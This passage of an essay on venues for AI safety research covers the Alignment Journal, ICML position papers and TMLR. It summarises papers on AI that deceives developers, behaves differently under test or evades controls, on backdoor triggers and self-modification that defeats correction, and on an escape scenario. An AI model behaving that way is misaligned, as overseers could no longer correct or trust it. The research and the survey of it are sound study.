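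They called this formula a starting point and said they might change payments or drop them. By launch, the Alignment Journal had set its scope, its three acceptance criteria, and its rules on preprints and prior publication. On launch day it also promised on its home page to publish a summary with every paper and to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, but gave no amounts there.

### The board, the money and the first submissions

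Eight senior editors decide on papers and policy: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. Their fields include machine learning, mathematics, neuroscience and philosophy, and most have held university posts. Seven advisers help with strategy but don't normally handle papers. They include Paul Christiano, who originated RLHF; the computer scientist Scott Aaronson; and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at OpenAI and the University of Toronto who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

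The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added a smaller amount, and Riedel's employer, NTT Research, gave in-kind support. The journal's legal home is Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs ILIAD, though the founders expect the journal to become independent. When asked about money from AI companies, Riedel said the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit, but was more open to personal donations from the companies' current or former employees.

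The founders first hoped to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They began with invited papers and opened to everyone in October, as planned. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. That day, the website listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Riedel's eventual goal is to publish papers about a month after submission, but the first ones were bound to take longer because two of the four still had no reviewers.

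The list has three papers besides the one on AI panels. One examines when a slightly wrong measure of human values leads to catastrophe, another extends a theorem about what capable agents must know about their surroundings, and the third surveys the weaknesses of more than twenty proposed ways to control a superintelligent AI. All but the survey present mathematical results, and none is a purely conceptual argument, though the journal's scope allows them.

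### Prestige and insularity

A new journal has little prestige, and authors who publish in an archival one give up the chance to publish the same work at a conference. The founders admit this may deter researchers. They plan to give articles permanent identifiers and the journal a serial number, but universities that use databases such as Scopus may take years to count its papers, as TMLR's history shows. ICML is still the safer choice for a doctoral student with one good theorem. The review summary may partly make up for these disadvantages. A hiring committee outside the field can't easily judge a theorem in decision theory, but it can read a named expert's account of what the theorem achieves.

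The need for prestige also affects what the journal will publish. When a reader asked about speculative philosophy, Riedel replied that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new technical journal. The journal's later scope includes moral philosophy and agent foundations, and Lazar, a philosopher, is on the board. But an editor worried about looking soft will still find it easier to accept a theorem than an essay, and the first four papers offer no evidence to the contrary.

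The founders come from a fairly close community, and a reader complained that their announcement seemed to address regulars of the forum LessWrong. Riedel replied that they weren't targeting the forum, said "it's just how we tend to talk", and promised more conventional language. A more serious problem is that alignment researchers may certify one another's work. The value criterion refers to what alignment researchers need, the reviewers know whose paper they are reading, and the senior editors choose their own successors. Aaronson, now an adviser, co-authored one of the three sample papers from ODYSSEY.

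Reviewers from outside the field would be the best protection. The editors plan to use language models to find people in neighbouring disciplines whom they would not otherwise know, and payment gives a sceptical economist or statistician a reason to accept. An adviser can also act as ombudsman, hearing complaints against editors. It is too early to know how many outsiders will agree to review.

### Does paying reviewers work?

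The best evidence on paying reviewers comes from Cotton and colleagues' trial at a medical journal, discussed on the science blog NeuroDojo (2025). Offering $250 raised the share of invited reviewers who completed a review from 42% to 50%, and reviews arrived about a day sooner. Editors saw no noticeable difference in quality, though they did not grade about a third of the reviews. These gains are small for the money, since a journal with 1,000 reviewed submissions a year and three reviewers per paper would spend $750,000 annually.

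The Alignment Journal's scheme could have a different effect because it would pay considerably more and double the base rate for an excellent review. The $250 was a flat fee, which gave reviewers no reason to work harder. But a quality bonus requires the editor to grade every review, which the medical editors often failed to do. It also invites disputes, because reviewers may suspect that an editor pays friends more or rewards favourable reports. The founders list these risks, as well as the possibility that people who would have reviewed out of duty will start to see reviewing as a badly paid job.

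Some reviewers, including many government scientists and foreign students on certain visas, can't accept the money. The journal intends to let them direct it to a charity, which the founders admit is a weaker incentive.

Critics of paid review in general worry more about cost. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What's wrong with paying for peer review* (2021) argues that publishers would have to build systems for hundreds of thousands of small payments and would raise their prices to cover them. This objection hardly applies to a small journal that charges neither authors nor readers, but cost does limit how far others could copy the model. At $3,000 a paper, reviewing the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost about $65 million. Even a hundred papers a year would cost the Alignment Journal $300,000 in reviewers' fees, and its founders had announced funding only for the first year.

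### Overlap with other venues

The Unjournal, which mainly evaluates economics and policy research, already pays reviewers and publishes their reports and ratings. It is not a journal, so authors can still publish elsewhere. Its team asked in *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) whether it should cover more technical safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal's work. The two could divide the field fairly easily, since the Alignment Journal mostly excludes governance and The Unjournal has already evaluated governance papers.

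The overlap with TMLR is greater. All three mathematical papers on the launch list could have gone to TMLR, where the easier interest criterion would probably have given them a better chance of acceptance. Apparently their authors preferred expert reviewers and a specialist readership, or the founders invited them to submit. The Alignment Journal would be most useful for papers that fit TMLR's scope only loosely, such as a conceptual argument about systems that do not exist yet or an account of why a formalisation failed.

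## How much safety research the reformed venues have published

The Alignment Journal had published nothing on the day it opened, so a count of the safety research published through the reforms has to start with the older venues. The position-paper tracks are the best place to look because they explicitly invite arguments, and ICML's track has accepted enough papers in the past two years to sort by subject.

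### What existing counts leave out

Researchers have counted safety papers before, mostly to answer other questions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers that ten venues published from 2020 to 2025. It measures how many focus on safety, ethics or race, and whether their abstracts mention harm to people or name Black communities. Its machine-learning papers come from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, so it doesn't cover TMLR. It probably misses NeurIPS's position papers too, because it counts 5,286 NeurIPS papers for 2025, four fewer than the main track accepted.

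*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a larger collection of 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including SaTML, to study how much safety and ethics researchers collaborate. This collection also excludes TMLR, which is a journal. Even a clear rise in the share of safety papers in these collections would be weak evidence about the reforms, because nearly all the papers went through ordinary conference review.

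The most useful baseline for argument-driven work comes from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). It classified 92% of papers at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 as empirical (52,328 of 56,800) and set the rest aside as theoretical. Many of the theoretical papers presumably prove theorems, so papers that rest on argument alone must be well below 8% of the total.

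The safety literature also seems to consist largely of technical methods. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that the number of safety papers had grown since 2016, and that words such as "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" stood out in their titles and abstracts. These words suggest work on safe reinforcement learning, which tries to stop an agent from doing damage while it learns by trial and error, though word frequencies are crude evidence of what a literature contains.

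### ICML's position papers by subject

The table sorts ICML's position papers by their main claim. The 2025 column uses the 73 titles in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The 2026 column uses the titles and abstracts of the 215 papers that ICML listed before its July conference.

| Subject | What it includes | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon or catastrophic risk | Catastrophe, loss of human control, or dangers from AI far more capable or autonomous than today's | 1 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
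| Near-term safety, evaluation and governance | Safety, security and privacy of current AI; tests of what it can do; laws and institutions to control it | 30 (41%) | 58 (27%) |
| Other social questions | Other effects on people or the environment; how researchers run their field | 10 (14%) | 43 (20%) |
| Machine-learning method and theory | Everything else, including benchmarks that compare algorithms in one technical area | 32 (44%) | 109 (51%) |

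*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, is the only long-horizon paper from 2025. *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* counts as near-term safety because it presents the effects on jobs as a safety problem. If "safety" covered only accidents and misuse, the paper would belong under other social questions. *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* counts as method because the benchmarks it discusses compare algorithms for one kind of data.

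Another reader could easily move twenty of the 2026 papers between the three larger groups. The long-horizon group is more stable, but it also has borderline cases. The hardest to place is *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. They worry that AI will flood government agencies with more input than they can handle, concentrate control of infrastructure and flatten public debate. Kulveit and colleagues have similar fears, but this paper counts as near-term because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish these risks from existential ones and argue that they arise with current AI that assists people and doesn't replace them.

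Three more papers from 2025, such as *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, could count as long-horizon. Five more from 2026 could too, including one on military AI and one on the loss of human skills through dependence on AI. Including them all would raise the long-horizon totals to 4 of 73 in 2025 and 11 of 215 in 2026, about 5% in each year. Papers on how to build more general AI, such as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, would still be classed under method because they are not about its dangers.

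The rise from one long-horizon paper to five is not evidence of a trend. If the share had been the same in both years, the expected numbers would be 1.5 and 4.5. Most of the track's growth was on other topics. ICML accepted 142 more position papers in 2026 than in 2025. Method and theory accounted for 77 of the increase, and near-term safety, evaluation and governance for 28.

Of the 30 near-term papers in 2025, 13 discuss how to test AI systems, for example by comparing them with people or having outsiders evaluate them. Only four of that year's 73 titles contain the word "safety", and one more contains "alignment". Eight of the twelve papers selected for talks were near-term papers. The paper on gradual disempowerment was presented as a poster.

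These figures can't show whether reviewers are biased against long-horizon arguments. A 2% share of acceptances would be fair if such papers made up 2% of submissions, but if they made up 10%, reviewers would be rejecting them far more often than other papers. ICML could settle this by publishing the number of position papers submitted on each subject.

The subject labels also miss some safety research. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Kenny Peng and colleagues, is labeled as method, but it is part of the dispute over negative results from Google DeepMind and others. Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may work poorly when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but argue that they are still useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, including in safety audits. The negative results mostly don't test that claim, because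 nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of.

The 40 position papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 are too few for a similar count to mean much. At ICML's combined rate of six long-horizon papers in 288, a set of 40 would contain none about 43% of the time:

$$\left(1-\tfrac{6}{288}\right)^{40} \approx 0.43 .$$

### What the long-horizon papers argue

None of the five long-horizon abstracts from 2026 reports a new experiment, so ICML's reviewers accept arguments about future AI without data. That makes the track more open to such work than the conference's main criteria are. Still, the five make up only about one in every 1,300 papers the conference accepted.

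*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, by Rakshit Trivedi and colleagues, is the most theoretical. Researchers usually train an AI system as if the world had fixed rules. Once companies deploy the system, people and other AI systems adapt to it, and the patterns it learned stop holding. Suppose a trading system learns that a share price usually rises on Mondays. If it buys heavily every Friday, other traders notice and buy on Thursday, and the Monday rise disappears. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a more capable system would exploit such patterns harder and so destroy them sooner.

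Trivedi and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on how all the parties respond to one another, so developers can't simply add it to a finished system. They want researchers to train and test AI alongside other agents that adapt. The weak point is their assumption that a superintelligent system would remain solipsistic, since a system that good at solving problems might learn to model other agents' reactions without being trained to. They can reply that predicting others is different from cooperating with them, because predicting them also helps a system exploit them.

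In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin argue that developers pay too much attention to whether an agent behaves well today. An agent that rewrites itself to score better on its current task may lose some of its ability to learn, and people could then no longer correct it, even if it didn't resist correction on purpose. They propose a minimum level of learnability that no self-modification may breach. This would require measuring learnability in advance and enforcing the limit on a system that may predict the effects of its own changes better than its overseers can.

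*Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers*, by Fengyu Duan and colleagues, is closer to current practice. It divides deception by stage. A system might subvert its training, behave differently when it detects a test, or evade controls once it is in use. Duan and colleagues want developers to treat deception as a separate category of risk, because a deceived developer can't reliably find other risks. This is a strong reason to prioritize deception even if it is unlikely, provided that developers depend on tests a deceptive system could defeat.

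The other two papers argue for broad research programmes more than they analyse a particular way AI could go wrong. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argue that developers should solve the safety problems of open-ended agents, which generate new behaviour indefinitely, before deploying them widely. Youbang Sun and colleagues propose a safety framework modelled on the immune system, with defences that adapt as AI becomes more capable.

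Kulveit published in the track again in 2026, with Raymond Douglas, who also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, and two other colleagues. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* argues that testing AI mainly on whether it outperforms people working alone steers developers towards replacing people, and that researchers should test teams of people and AI instead. The paper counts as near-term evaluation, but it shares the earlier paper's concern about replacing people. Long-horizon researchers can evidently frame their work to suit the track's preference for timely subjects, and a count by subject will miss work framed this way.

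### Safety research in TMLR

A small sample of TMLR papers looks much like those at an ordinary conference. Of the first 28 accepted papers in TMLR's announcement of 31 May 2026, five concern safety in a broad sense, and none deals with long-horizon risk. The five are Tan and Gong's position paper on machine unlearning, a survey of models that base their predictions on concepts people can understand, a method for spotting unfamiliar images, a defence against backdoors, and a study of whether an AI system's stated reasoning matches its answers.

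The defence against backdoors, by Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues, searches for the hidden trigger much as a chess program searches for a good move. It tries sequences of events to find one that makes the trained agent misbehave, then steers the agent away from such sequences without retraining it. In a simulated contest between humanoid robots, the defence raised the affected agent's win rate from 35% to 53%.

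Zhichao Xu and colleagues studied language models that search the web while they reason. They found that models trained only to get the final answer right often did poorly on three checks: whether the searches followed from the reasoning, whether the reasoning used the search results, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. Rewarding models for doing well on these checks during training improved both their reasoning and their answers. This matters to anyone who hopes to supervise AI by reading its reasoning.

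A sixth paper, *Soft Preference Optimization*, has "Aligning" in its title but is about keeping a model's outputs varied, so it doesn't count here. The sample is also too small to estimate a rate. If 2% of TMLR's papers were on long-horizon risk, a sample of 28 would include none more than half the time.

TMLR's main contribution to safety so far is probably a series of long surveys that set research agendas. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and colleagues (2023), separates the problems that better versions of RLHF might solve from those that require a different approach. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Usman Anwar and colleagues (2024), describes 18 challenges. In 2025 TMLR published similar papers on technical AI governance and on interpretability.

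These surveys suit TMLR unusually well. They are far too long for a conference, and the journal asks for open problems in surveys, so their authors can say what the field should work on without having to defend it as a position. But they mostly cover existing methods and models, and a danger that nobody has studied yet can appear only as an open question.

### From first posting to acceptance

Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint in late January 2025, just before ICML's deadline on the 30th. Their premise is that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers, and companies on workers and customers. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work and judgement, that dependence weakens, and people lose the influence it gave them. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a company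 that no longer needs workers can lobby a government that no longer needs their taxes. People could permanently lose control of their future this way without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an instruction.

The argument depends on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. Pensioners and severely disabled people keep their votes and legal rights in many countries, although the economy does not depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that those protections exist in societies where most other people are still needed. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial test. Many of them treat their citizens badly, although Norway does not.

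The most visible difference between the preprint and the ICML paper is the title. The preprint was called *Gradual Disempowerment*, with a subtitle about systemic existential risks from incremental AI development. The ICML title is a flat statement that humanity faces such a risk. A position paper track favors a clear thesis, whereas TMLR pushes authors to narrow their claims. The title became bolder even though its central claim is a forecast that nobody can yet test.

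The preprint was public about three months before ICML announced its decisions, so the paper's first readers did not come through the conference. Acceptance gave it an archival record and exposed it to machine-learning researchers who don't read the Alignment Forum. We can't tell from the preprint's date whether the track played any part in the paper being written. The authors may have finished it when they did because of the deadline, or they may have submitted a finished paper because a suitable deadline was two days away.

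The TMLR surveys had also circulated for about five months before the journal published them. Casper and colleagues posted theirs in July 2023, and it appeared in TMLR in December. Anwar and colleagues posted theirs in April 2024, and it appeared in September. Projects with dozens of authors also take a long time to organise, and both groups had good reasons to write their surveys whether or not TMLR existed. TMLR contributed expert review and formal publication for papers too long for any conference to print in full.

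Ordinary conference tracks have occasionally accepted long-horizon arguments too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann posted in August 2022, argues that AI trained with current methods could learn to deceive its developers and seek power in pursuit of goals nobody intended. ICLR accepted it to its main track seventeen months later, in January 2024. The reforms were therefore not the first route to publication for such work, though one paper is poor evidence that ordinary tracks were widely open to it.

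Much of the most influential conceptual work has never had an archival version. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues posted in 2016, turned worries about advanced AI into research problems such as preventing harmful side effects, and became one of the field's most cited papers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two of the systems debate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, asked how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. They published it as an online document and offered prizes for solutions. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is another influential conceptual paper without an archival version.

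All four appeared before ICML opened its position track and before TMLR accepted its first paper. They show that important conceptual work can appear and spread without a reformed venue, but not that such venues are unnecessary, because we only know about the arguments that succeeded without one. Most of these authors worked at well-known laboratories or research institutes that paid them to think about the problem, and had colleagues who would read whatever they wrote. A doctoral student in a department that judges students by how many papers they publish might have had an equally good idea and dropped it.

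Some authors still avoid archival venues even though they now have the choice. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on their own website. It describes in detail a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and escapes human control. They wanted to reach policymakers and the public quickly. ICML could have offered them little, and its page limit would have forced them to cut most of the detail that made the scenario worth discussing.

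### What would have been written anyway

A venue's list of papers doesn't show how many were written because of the venue. ICML accepted five long-horizon position papers in 2026, and its track could have prompted anywhere from none to all five. The list also leaves out papers that were written for the track, rejected, and then published elsewhere.

If an argument was public before the conference announced its track, the track did not cause it. But comparing dates becomes useless once a track is well established, because every later author could have written with it in mind. Counting preprints as well as accepted papers doesn't solve this problem, and it can count the same work twice because, as *Mind the Gap!* points out, many authors post a paper on arXiv while they wait for a conference's decision.

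Following rejected papers would be more informative. NeurIPS turned down 456 of the position papers it fully considered in 2025. If most of them later appeared in some other form, such papers can become public without the track. This still wouldn't show how many papers authors wrote only because the track existed. Rejected authors also had only about four weeks to post freely on arXiv before it announced its rule on position papers, which complicates the comparison.

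A better approach would count all the conceptual safety papers in the field, wherever they appear, and compare their growth with that of similar work in a field without a position track. Suppose the field with the track goes from $A_0$ papers a year to $A_1$, while the comparison field goes from $B_0$ to $B_1$. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the extra work due to the track is

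$$A_1 - A_0\,\frac{B_1}{B_0} .$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that conceptual safety papers rise from 40 a year to 60 after a track opens, while papers in the comparison field rise from 20 to 28. At the comparison field's growth rate, safety papers would have reached 56, so the track accounts for the other four. If the track itself published 15 of the 60, counting its acceptances would overstate its effect almost fourfold.

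A fair comparison is hard to find. ICML opened its position track little more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, when public interest in AI risk was rising quickly, so conceptual work on safety would probably have grown faster than conceptual work in most other fields even without the track. Comparing ICML with a conference that has no position track doesn't help much, because the same people submit to both.

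The easiest way to get evidence would be to ask authors. NeurIPS already asks them why a paper suits its position track, and it could also ask when they began the work, whether they began it for the track, and what they would have done with the idea otherwise. They should answer before the decision, because accepted authors may give the track too much credit and rejected authors too little. Some would still guess wrongly about what they would have done, but their dated notes and drafts could at least confirm when they began.

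Such a survey would miss people who never submitted their ideas. In *There are futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see*, another ICML position paper from 2026, Sobhan Lotfi and colleagues argue that a field that selects ideas mainly by benchmark scores loses many that look uncompetitive at first, and that making AI safe may depend on discoveries nobody can specify in advance. They compare research to evolution, where a trait that evolved for one purpose can later become decisive for another, but only if it survives until then. They propose long-term funding and protected venues for work that can't be compared on a benchmark. The argument is plausible, but the ideas that would prove it were never written down. The nearest available evidence would be researchers' own accounts of which projects they dropped because they saw nowhere to publish them, and whether they resumed any of them after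 a suitable venue opened.
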